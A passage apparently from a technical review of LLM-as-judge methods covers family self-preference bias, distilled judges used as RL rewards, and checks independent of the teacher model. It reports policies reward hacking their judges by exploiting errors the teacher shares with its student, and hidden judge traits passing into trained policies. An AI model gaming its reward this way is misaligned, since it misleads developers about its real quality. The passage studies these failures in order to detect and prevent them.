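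The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers, but a small trained classifier identified which of the three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time. Style seems to cause part of the bias, since rewriting the answers in a neutral style cut the score between GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%. In a separate test with human labels, step-by-step reasoning reduced the bias only from 17.8 to 15.6, so reasoning is unlikely to remove the problem. A correction estimated from held-out examples reduced the bias to 7.3.

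Later studies measure the bias more carefully. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) compares how much support the same candidate gets from a judge in its own family and from other judges, so a strong candidate isn't mistaken for a favoured one. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) adds human labels as a baseline. If people prefer a model's answers 50% of the time, unrelated judges 54% and a related judge 62%, the related judge is 12 points above the human rate. Unrelated judges are also 4 points above it, so only the remaining 8 points suggest favouritism. *PRIMEAPE* found that this remainder was positive for most of the related pairs it tested.

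The bias isn't universal. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) made similar corrections and found no significant effect for any of three model families, so developers have to measure it for each judge. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) proposes flagging a bias only if the judge differs from an unrelated control judge in the predicted direction and the 95% interval excludes zero. It applies this rule to a Claude judge scoring models trained on Claude's outputs, which is close to the risk for a distilled judge.

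The simplest precaution is to exclude any judge from the same vendor family as the model under test, as *CoEval* (2026) does. For a distilled judge, this rule should cover the teacher's family as well as the student's. It would then bar RM-R1's instruct judges from comparing models from Alibaba, OpenAI or Anthropic, or other models trained on outputs from o3 or Claude.

### Training a policy with the judge

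Using a judge as a reward is the hardest test, because training keeps changing the policy's answers in whatever way raises the score. Liu and colleagues compared judges as rewards in the setup where gpt-oss-120b is both the teacher and the standard.

All verdict-only judges, from 1.7B to 14B, led to severe reward hacking. Most policies eventually earned the highest possible score from their own judge, but their scores from gpt-oss-120b rose at first and then fell. With larger judges, these scores peaked higher and fell later. Penalising the policy for moving away from its starting point did not prevent the reward hacking. Reasoning judges trained by reinforcement learning without distillation failed in a similar way.

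Policies trained with the distilled 4B and 8B judges also earned nearly the highest score from their own judge, but their scores from gpt-oss-120b kept rising. Progress was slow for the first 700 to 1,000 steps, then much faster.

| Judge used as the reward | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | Policies' final scores from gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, verdict only | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, verdict only, with rubrics | 89.7 | Low |
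| 4B, reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | Low |
| 8B, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Low |
| 4B, distilled | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, distilled | 89.3 | High |

Agreement on held-out answers did not predict which judges would work for training a policy. The distilled 4B judge and the undistilled 8B judge had almost the same agreement but opposite results. The held-out answers came from ordinary models, while a policy in training finds unusual answers that its judge overrates. Liu and colleagues believe that access to the teacher's reasoning explains the different results, perhaps because the student learns from it how the teacher would judge unfamiliar answers.

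Distillation helped some judges more than others. Policies trained with a distilled 1.7B judge still got worse, though less than with a verdict-only judge of the same size. Distilling shorter reasoning into the 8B judge also gave worse results, with the most reward hacking at the lowest reasoning effort.

Liu and colleagues found that the policies achieved their high scores partly by exploiting weaknesses that the teacher shared with the distilled judges, so the scores did not mean that the policies had become equally good at helping users.

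### Why the teacher's approval is not enough

The student's score for an answer can be written as

$$s_{\text{student}} = q + e_{\text{teacher}} + e_{\text{student}}$$

where $q$ is the answer's real quality, $e_{\text{teacher}}$ is the teacher's error, and $e_{\text{student}}$ is the difference between the student's score and the teacher's. Policy training raises the total and can do so through any of the three terms. The teacher's own score is $q + e_{\text{teacher}}$, so comparing it with the student's can reveal a rise in $e_{\text{student}}$ but not in $e_{\text{teacher}}$. The better a student copies its teacher, the more completely it copies $e_{\text{teacher}}$ too.

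A different language model may also miss the problem. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, a Llama-3.1-8B policy trained with the distilled 4B judge scored 89.6% on the creative-writing section of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, just above DeepSeek-R1 at 89.2%. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI, which might explain part of the overlap, but even unrelated models learn from much of the same public text. *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* (2026) uses separate models for training and evaluation and acknowledges this limit. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) also warns against treating agreement between related models as independent verification.

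An independent check needs a standard that did not come from the teacher. The developer can run tests on the policy's code or compare its maths answers with known solutions. For open-ended requests, people need to compare the trained policy's answers with the starting model's, without knowing which is which. With 200 such comparisons on new requests, a win rate above about 57% would be unlikely to arise by chance. More than one person should judge close pairs, because people often disagreed on Sage's hard questions.

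The developer should make these comparisons at several checkpoints during training. If the judge's scores keep rising while the human win rate stays flat or falls, they should stop the run and go back to an earlier checkpoint. A sudden jump in reward, like the one after 700 to 1,000 steps, is a good reason to read a sample of answers immediately, even if the teacher's scores are rising too.

Some inherited preferences are too subtle to notice by reading answers. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a judge's hidden traits can pass to a policy through the judge's scores alone. It proposes checking the judge before training the policy. The judge scores the policy's own candidate answers, and the check tests whether those scores favour any trait on a predefined list over its opposite. This takes far less compute than training a policy, but it can find only the traits on the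 list.
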